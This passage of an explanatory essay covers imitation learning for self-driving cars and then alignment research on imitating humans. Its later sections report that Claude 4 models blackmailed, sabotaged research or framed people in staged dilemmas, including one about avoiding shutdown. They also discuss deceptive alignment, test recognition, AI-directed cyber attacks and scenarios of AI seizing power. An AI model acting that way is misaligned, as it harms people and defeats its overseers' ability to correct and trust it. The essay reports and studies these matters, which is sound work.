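A small λ therefore corrects the driver's lapses, but it also weakens good habits that conflict with the reward. For example, pulling over for an ambulance takes a car within a metre of the road's edge, so with a small λ the car would do it less readily than the recorded drivers did. Lu and colleagues chose the balance by trial and error.

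In states missing from the recordings, the cloning term gives little guidance, so the reward mostly determines what the policy learns. No expert has to label those states, which is the main practical advantage over DAgger.

The researchers found hard cases by training a classifier to predict which recorded scenes would cause an existing Waymo planner to crash or nearly crash. The table shows policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure is any collision or departure from the road. The last column compares the distance the policy covered with the distance the human driver covered.

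| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all test scenes | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of scenes, the combined policy had 55% fewer failures than plain cloning and more than 38% fewer than adversarial imitation. The second number is the paper's headline figure. Across all the test scenes, the combined policy failed slightly more often than adversarial imitation, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs.

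The combined policy also did not travel as far, probably because the reward included nothing for progress. In a separate test, a small reward for progress got the car noticeably further without many more failures, but a large one made it less safe. The policy trained on the reward alone swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one scene, it slowed in an intersection and the car behind ran into it.

All the other traffic in these experiments repeated its recorded movements. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 of the combined policy's failures by cause and found that in 15 of them, a recorded vehicle drove into the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. The same was true of 6 out of 40 failures for adversarial imitation. Some of the combined policy's failures would therefore probably not have happened on a real road. The replayed pedestrians also could not learn to take advantage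 of the car.

### Practice with copies and a little human driving

In self-play, every simulated driver is a copy of the policy being trained, so the traffic reacts to what the policy does. But the copies can settle on conventions that people don't share. For example, driving on either side of the road is equally safe if everyone uses the same side, so a reward for arriving without a crash can't determine which side the cars choose.

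One way to deal with this is to write more rewards. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier system, Gigaflow, that produced natural-looking, cautious driving without any human recordings. It needed nine individually tuned reward terms and random variation in the simulated world, so the designers' choices supplied some of what recordings usually provide.

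Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to avoid that tuning. Their method has two stages:

1. They train a clone on 200 nine-second recordings of expert drivers at the wheel of Waymo cars. This is 30 minutes of driving in total.
2. They train a new policy from scratch by self-play. It earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It also pays a penalty for differing from the clone.

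With τ as the clone and π as the new policy, the penalty in state *s* is

λ Σₐ τ(a | s) log[τ(a | s) / π(a | s)].

Minimising this penalty trains the new policy to imitate the clone. Unlike in Lu and colleagues' method, the penalty applies in the states that the new policy reaches, not just in recorded ones. The clone serves as an expert that is always available, but it is a weak one. On its own, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes, compared with 97% for the final policy.

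The self-play stage covers 20 billion steps, equal to more than 60 years of driving, and training takes 15 hours in total on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues then tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes, where everyone else followed a recorded path. SMART, the imitation method in the table, also gets some closed-loop training.

| Method | Human driving used | Collisions that were the car's fault | Left the road |
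|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The combined method used about 2,500 times less human driving data than the full SMART model and caused fewer than half as many collisions. Its overall success rate was nearly the same as that of self-play alone (96.8% and 96.7%), but it left the road more often, so it is not clearly an improvement for someone standing on the pavement.

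The stronger evidence is that severe collisions were much rarer with human data. In 10,000 scenes, self-play alone caused about 50 collisions with a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, enough to make serious injury much more likely, while the version with human data caused about one.

The human data also seem to have made the car more considerate. Judging from videos, Cornelisse and colleagues say it kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. It took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for a car trained by self-play alone.

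Self-play alone produced hurried driving because rewards were discounted by 1% per step. Arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸ = 0.68 points, and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53. The car therefore gets about 30% more reward for rushing, even though the reward appears to cover only arrivals and crashes. The human recordings partly offset this incentive.

The 30 minutes cover only the recorded actions the clone learned from. The maps, starting positions and destinations came from a much larger set of recordings, up to 50,000 scenes. The clone also learned only from drivers, but the same policy controlled the simulated pedestrians and cyclists, so the car practised around pedestrians whose behaviour was not learned from real ones.

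No people took part in the tests. The other road users replayed recorded movements in one set and followed a simple rule for keeping a safe gap in another. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the rate of collisions that were the car's fault rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, partly because some recorded vehicles cut in too abruptly for any driver to avoid them.

### How much of the benefit comes from self-play

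The policies above received exact positions for nearby cars and people, but a real car has to rely on sensors. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) extended self-play to policies that drive from camera images. Training the large camera-based model by trial and error would be too slow, so they first trained a small teacher that received exact positions. The teacher then corrected the camera-based policy, as in DAgger, in simple scenes made of boxes and lines. Finally, they adapted the policy's vision to real photographs. Because the teacher is a program, it can correct millions of mistakes without tiring, and the policy makes those mistakes in simulation, where nobody gets hurt.

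The table shows scores in a realistic simulator built from real street scenes, for policies with the same network.

| Training | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 18.6 |
| Corrections, with only one car controlled by the policy | 30.1 |
| Corrections, with every car controlled by the policy | 33.2 |

Correcting the policy in the states it reached accounted for 11.5 of the 14.6 points gained, and practising among copies of itself added only about 3. Cloning stopped improving after roughly 100 million training steps, while self-play with corrections kept improving.

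Cloning from human drivers did beat self-play in one comparison. With a stronger network, the clone scored 32.5 on the most extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, while the self-play policy scored 21.6. Rowe and colleagues examined the runs and found that the clone tended to drive fast enough to escape. The self-play policy yielded and often got stuck, which resembles the freezing robot problem. Across all the scenes, the clone's collisions happened at an average of 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for the self-play policy.

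This method used no human driving demonstrations, but the teacher's reward had many terms, including ones for collisions and comfort. The researchers randomly varied the weights of these terms so that the simulated drivers ranged from cautious to aggressive. Pedestrians and cyclists only replayed recordings, so the policy had no practice with ones who react to the car. Rowe and colleagues expect the best real-world policies to combine self-play with human data.

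### Giving the reasons

A developer can explain to a language model why some conduct is better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic after its Claude 4 models behaved badly in staged dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model working as an office agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has information it could use for blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats without the software tools that an agent uses. They think that in unfamiliar agent tasks the models fell back on what they had learned from pretraining data, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous AI.

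Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
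| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In every example in the second row, an AI declined to do something very similar to what the test tempted it to do, yet the rate fell by only a third. To get the answers with reasoning, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, collected the responses and removed the instruction before training. The most effective instruction also asked the AI to be open and to leave final decisions to people, so the responses may have improved in other ways besides their reasoning.

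The advice in the last row is quite different from the test, because the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. The model trained on this advice also did best on a separate automated audit of its behaviour, whereas training directly on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. A builder who trains on such dilemmas can therefore get a good test score while learning less about how the model will behave elsewhere.

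The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related tests, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

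Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models trained on the same examples of good conduct can adopt different values if they first trained on different written specifications. The examples fit several rules, as with the driver who always stopped at painted stripes, and the specification affects which rule the model learns.

All the training in the table is still imitation, since the model learns to predict the words of example answers, but those words now include reasons. The network that did best in the crossing game had a similar advantage, because it copied a demonstrator that already had three written principles.

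OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from an experiment with 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose to behave well, including their reasons for rejecting the alternative. The documents improved a small model's answers to questions similar to the training material. On tests where the model acted as an agent, its average score did not differ significantly from that of a model trained without the documents, or even one trained on stories of AIs behaving badly.

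The two companies' results may differ because OpenAI left out later safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Kutasov and colleagues' documents also described a particular character in more detail. OpenAI also raises the possibility that such documents make a model better at recognising tests rather than better behaved, which is a concern for any result based on staged dilemmas.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to study the inner workings of its models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber attacks at real people and systems. Stated reasons can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet predict which situations.

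### When the reward or the principle is wrong

Some methods combine recordings of people's behaviour with a reward or a written principle. The AI learns conventions from the recordings, such as how closely to follow the car in front. The reward or principle specifies what matters when the recordings leave out a situation or show people behaving badly. Using both makes sense because nobody can deduce which side of the road to use from "don't hit people", and that rule is easy to write down.

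But rewards and principles can also be wrong. Cornelisse and colleagues' simple reward encouraged rushing. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing their training examples with a preference model, a network trained to score answers as people would. This worked even worse than their basic method, and they think the model judged proper conduct poorly in these dilemmas. One flawed written principle was the crossing game's advice that the vehicle should be more assertive.

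When a choice is explicit, a written rule is easier to check and correct than a learned habit. If a one-metre gap is too small for cyclists, the builder can change the number. But few people who read "1 point for arriving" would notice that the discount rate also rewards speeding up. A builder therefore needs to test for things the training didn't reward, such as how long the car makes other people wait.

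### Choosing what to add

The best addition depends on why the imitator failed.

| Problem | What to try first | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its own errors lead it into unfamiliar situations | Simulated practice, with a reward or a teacher's corrections | The simulator may omit things such as debris or bad weather |
| People change their behaviour around it | Practice with simulated people who react, including some who exploit it | Real people may react differently |
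| It drives safely but strangely | A penalty for differing from a clone of people | The clone may have bad habits |
| It copies a common bad habit | A reward against the habit, or a fixed limit | The builder may overlook other habits |
| A language model behaves well only in familiar situations | Stated reasons and more varied examples | The reasons may be wrong or fail to carry over |
| It lacks information that the expert had | Better sensors, or an expert who answers questions during training | Better sensors may add misleading cues |

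Simulated practice takes few resources once a good simulator exists, but simulating pedestrians realistically is hard, and none of the driving studies above has done it. Training on stated reasons needs relatively little text, but it requires someone to choose the principles and a model that can already write good answers from them.

Missing information is the hardest problem to fix with any of these additions. If a car can't detect a pedestrian's nod, a strong enough penalty for collisions will teach it to brake whether or not the pedestrian nods. That is safe, but a pedestrian who nodded the car through has to wait until it detects that nobody is crossing.

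## Whether a very accurate imitator of people would be safe

Many of the failures described so far happen because a machine copies people imperfectly, so it drifts off the road, misses a nod or learns the wrong rule. Better sensors, more varied recordings and larger networks may reduce these faults, which raises the question of what problems would remain if a machine could copy people almost perfectly. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have mostly debated this with an extreme outcome in mind, an AI that takes control of the world and wipes out humanity.

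### Why a good copy would not take over the world

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced algorithm trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept everyone's death if they did. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Training discourages this because it makes an imitator harder to tell apart from the people it imitates.

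Suppose a judge watches a complete run by either the person or the imitator, with equal chances of each. If even the best possible judge is right only (1 + δ)/2 of the time, the probability of any event is at most δ higher with the imitator than with the person. For a judge who is right 50.5% of the time, δ is 1%, so the imitator has at most a 1% chance of doing something that people never do. That limit is far too high for extinction, and it applies only to the kinds of situation in which the judge compared the two.

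Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, several of which involve a component inside the imitator that pursues its own goal. In one of them, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting people well may require a component that decides what to pay attention to, and that this component might find that controlling humanity would improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever affected a computation that ends when the prediction comes out. The component may need detailed knowledge of the Earth, but a model of how its own choices could change the Earth would add complexity without improving its predictions.

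Yudkowsky also argues that an imitator that can simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that being able to plan is different from carrying out a plan. To imitate someone buying computer parts, the imitator may work out which emails that person would send, but this only puts numbers in memory. Their reply is less reassuring about software that actually sends the emails, although an accurate imitator would still send the ones a person would have sent.

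A 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues describes deceptive alignment, in which a component with its own goal behaves well during training to avoid being changed, then pursues that goal after release. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples concern reinforcement learning. A deceptive imitator would also need a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the deceptive component would be useful only for approving that part's answers, and a fixed "yes" would work just as well. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect training to gradually remove the component, but concede that this depends on the network's design.

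Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested a more exotic objection. A predictor might give real weight to the hypothesis that its data are broadcast by distant intelligent beings who will insert a harmful "mistake" at a crucial moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that it is simpler to suppose that the data come from a world like ours than from beings imitating one. Christiano thought only that the objection might be correct for the systems people will build.

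In the other, which Cohen and Hutter draw from a story by Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to treat its past actions as the start of a story about a superintelligent machine, and continues the story. They reply that human writers don't know how to take over the real world, so an accurate imitation of one wouldn't produce a working plan. Their reply covers only harms beyond human ability, so it doesn't cover blackmail, as in Anthropic's staged dilemmas.

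### Planning like a person, without the limits

The sixth objection comes from Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make many decisions by planning, so a flexible learner trained on those decisions should acquire something like a planning process, though probably not exactly the same one. People plan over a limited period, or stop once the result is good enough, and the learner might reproduce the planning without these limits.

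Suppose the recordings show office workers trying to get refunds from an airline. Each worker sends a few emails and then gives up. A planner with the same goal but no limit on effort would keep going, and might find that threatening the airline's staff works better than writing to them. If it pursued the goal far enough, it would seek control over people, because control helps with almost any goal.

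In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum discussion of whether imitators could prevent dangerous AI, Cohen argued that the recordings are evidence against the explanation that the worker is an unlimited planner. If that explanation gives a worker a 1% chance of giving up, and the ordinary human explanation gives 90%, each recording of a worker giving up cuts the odds of the unlimited planner by a factor of 90. Five such recordings cut them by a factor of about six billion. Cohen and Hutter add that no human has ever made a plan so thorough that it involved taking over the world just to be sure it worked.

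Krueger replied that neural networks may learn in jumps. A network might learn how to plan in general before it learns the human limits, and it would be dangerous in between. A builder can keep a half-trained network away from email and other tools, but still has to know when it has learned the limits. If nobody in the recordings sent more than ten emails, the recordings contain no evidence about when a person who had sent eleven would stop.

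Krueger also gives reasons for doubt, including that small mistakes in copying may be fairly harmless. Cohen has the stronger argument about catastrophe, because a planner bent on world domination would be a poor match for almost any recording of people. An assistant only somewhat more persistent than a person would match much better, so the recordings may not rule it out, even though the airline's staff would notice the difference.

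### Whether people lacked the will or the power

In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's essay (Grilo, 2024), Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has ever taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. History therefore offers little evidence about what people, or a faithful copy of them, would do with that much power.

Grilo replied that most people stop wanting more at some point, and that someone who received $10 million would have little desire to take risks to reach $10 trillion. Barnett disagreed and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without other people's broad consent, assuming they could really get and spend it.

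No recording shows a person with power over everyone, so even a perfect score on the recordings wouldn't show what an imitator would do in that position. Cohen and Hutter's point about extinction partly holds, because most people, however powerful, would not want their own families to die. But it doesn't rule out tyranny, because if many of the recorded people would have seized power given the chance, an imitator that seized it would be copying them accurately.

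Barnett agrees that imitators are probably safe, but mainly because he expects them to be too weak to take over. Cohen's 2019 proposal would have made them strong. He asked whether a very large number of imitators, thinking much faster than people do, could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Even if each imitator behaved like an ordinary person, the group would have power that no ordinary person has had.

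Individual imitators might also exceed human ability. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only has to multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but a model predicting what comes after 3,233 has to factor it, which is much harder for large numbers. Perfect prediction would therefore require abilities that the writers lacked. A real network may never acquire them, since it can predict most text well without factoring anything.

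In the same forum discussion, Geoffrey Miller raised the separate problem that some people do want mass death. Grilo answered that extremist groups can't afford to train the most powerful models, and put the cost of Google's Gemini at $630 million. But a model trained on a large part of the internet can imitate many kinds of writer, including extremists, so its builder has to control whom it imitates in use as well as whose writing it is trained on.

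### When the imitator can't do what the person does

So far we have assumed that the imitator is at least as capable as the people it copies. Christiano's *Against mimicry* starts from the fact that real machines are better than people at some things and worse at others. He grants that a machine would avoid most catastrophes if it did exactly what its user would do, but he objects that a machine that can't do this may copy the wrong part of the user's behavior.

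In his example, a person tries to stack blocks in about three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as the person does. Suppose the robot's slow method always works, and the robot uses it with probability *q* and otherwise knocks the pile over. The person never stacks slowly, so the two do the same thing only if both knock the pile over, which has a probability of 0.05(1 − *q*).

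| Robot's policy | Chance of doing the same as the person | Piles completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 100% |
| Stacks slowly half the time | 2.5% | 50% |
| Always knocks the pile over | 5% | 0% |

By this measure, a robot that fails every time is the best imitation of a skilled person. Behavioural cloning gives the same result. The robot can't succeed at fast stacking any more often than it already does, and the recordings contain no slow stacking, so its score improves only when it knocks over more piles.

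A self-driving vehicle could make the same mistake. Suppose a heavy van imitates recordings of a skilled driver in a fast car, who overtakes a cyclist through a short gap in the oncoming traffic. If the van copies as much of this as it can, it will pull out but be too slow to finish overtaking. Waiting behind the cyclist would be better for everyone, but the recordings contain no example of this because the driver never had to wait.

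Cohen replies in *Just Imitate Humans?* that a good enough learner will copy everything it can learn, and that wanting it simply to solve the task amounts to wishing for a more capable kind of safe AI. That is a fair defence of imitation as a way to avoid catastrophe, but it doesn't address the cyclist's case.

Christiano suggests a partial remedy in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The person does the task in a way the machine can copy, while a second AI tries to tell the two apart. Each tries to pass for the other, but the person must always complete the task. The person would learn to stack the blocks slowly, for example. The remedy works only if the two share some way of doing the task, which they wouldn't if the person could only walk across a room and the robot could only crawl.

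### Copying people without becoming like them

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that training an AI to act like a human would not make it human inside. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page that accompanies the book, points out that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. Another page, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, compares a language model to an excellent actress who could learn to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar very well while staying sober.

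Their underlying claim is that kindness depends on the brain a child starts with as well as on upbringing. An AI has a different structure and origin, so the same lessons needn't have the same effect. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic discusses a contrasting view that AI systems are something like digital humans. It acknowledges that this may seem the least intuitive way to think of them, given how much their networks and training differ from brains and evolution.

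Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't depend on this, because it concerns only what the imitator does. If the actress always behaves exactly as a drunk would, she is no more dangerous to the other customers than another drunk would be. The difference between her and a real drunk matters if something happens that no drunk in the bar has ever faced, or if someone starts paying her for results.

### Rewards that exploit the imitator's uncertainty

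Developers often train a language model by imitation and then use reinforcement learning to improve it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original imitator. The combined objective used in driving has a similar purpose. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why the penalty may not prevent harmful behaviour. If π is the agent's policy and τ is the imitator's, the penalty is

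KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) log₂[π(a) / τ(a)],

where *a* can be a single action or a whole sequence of them. An agent that always does something the imitator would do once in 1,000 times pays about 10 bits.

The penalty measures the distance from the imitator, not from the person. If a person would never drive onto the pavement but the imitator gives it a 1% chance, an agent can do so 1% of the time and pay nothing. In familiar situations, good training makes such errors small. In new ones, a careful imitator has to remain unsure what the person would do, and an agent that seeks reward can exploit this uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues' proof works roughly as follows:

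1. The imitator considers many explanations of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to simple ones.
2. For each explanation there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time. After that, it predicts that the person will do whatever earns the most reward.
3. The event isn't in the recordings, so they fit both versions equally well.
4. If describing the switch takes *D* extra bits, the variant keeps at least 1/2ᴰ as much weight as the original.
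5. Once the event happens, the agent can pursue the reward for a total penalty of about *D* bits, however long it continues.

With *D* = 20, the imitator acting alone would make the switch about one time in a million. An agent allowed a total penalty of 20 bits could make the switch every time. Spread over the next 10,000 actions, that penalty would average 0.002 bits per action, so the imitation would look nearly perfect to a developer who watched the average.

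More recordings help very little, because simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after enormous amounts of training. The switch would be catastrophic if the agent could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering.

The proof concerns an idealised predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral generated the student's replies. The agent earned more reward when those replies sounded more positive, but it had to stay close to what Mixtral predicted a teacher would say.

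An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the limit on the total penalty was 29 bits per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. With half that limit, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and judged Mixtral's unmodified teacher better than the agent with the higher limit in 89% of cases and better than the one with the lower limit in 85%. Making the conversations longer without raising the total limit didn't make silence less frequent.

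The experiment shows that a reward can push a real model into behaviour that people would rarely show, even under a fairly tight limit. The teacher's silence was also rude, and Cohen and colleagues note that the student would probably find it condescending. But the silence was not catastrophic, and the experiment had only a few training runs and a poor reward. It also doesn't confirm that the behaviour with the highest reward is generally simple, which the proof requires.

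As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when plausible explanations of a person's behavior disagree. It gives each action the lowest probability found in any of those explanations. Suppose three explanations of a driver give "go" probabilities of 90%, 70% and 0%, and "wait" the rest. The lowest values are 0% for going and 10% for waiting, so the imitator asks a person the other 90% of the time. If the true explanation is among the three, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than the real driver is. A penalty based on this imitator therefore does exclude anything the driver would never do.

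According to Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), requests for help quickly become rarer as the imitator learns. But the exact method needs too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues don't know of a practical approximation they would trust where a catastrophe is possible. Help also takes time, and Waymo's cars have waited for confirmation in the middle of intersections where the traffic lights were out.

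Cohen co-wrote both this paper and the essay that defends imitation, and the two are consistent. The essay covers systems that only imitate and warns that agents trained to pursue long-term rewards could be far more dangerous. Most current chatbots are also trained with reinforcement learning, so the essay's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them.

### Avoiding catastrophe and being considerate

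Cohen and Hutter's essay concerns something that people have never done, so a faithful copy of people would also be very unlikely to do it, at least in situations like those in the recordings. Someone can accept this argument and still refuse to let the copy drive past a school, because showing that it would be considerate requires evidence that the recorded people nearly always were.

The more accurately an AI imitates people, the stronger the argument that it won't cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. But greater accuracy doesn't remove copied bad habits that carry no such risk, like cutting in front of pedestrians. An accurate copy also isn't necessarily safe in the ordinary sense, since a perfect copy of average drivers would injure people about as often as they do.

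Cohen's work distinguishes between the two claims. The proof about rewards assumes only that the demonstrator can be trusted to avoid particular bad outcomes. In the 2019 discussion, when a commenter asked what would happen if imitators began to suspect they were not human, Cohen considered such problems minor compared with the risk of everyone dying. That priority is reasonable for someone trying to prevent extinction, but a company that puts an imitator on the road has to care about smaller harms too.

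Copying can even make an ordinary level of rudeness worse. A human driver who cuts in may get an angry look or a lecture from a passenger, and may drive better the next day. But 100,000 cars running the same fixed policy will keep cutting in until someone at the company notices and changes the software.
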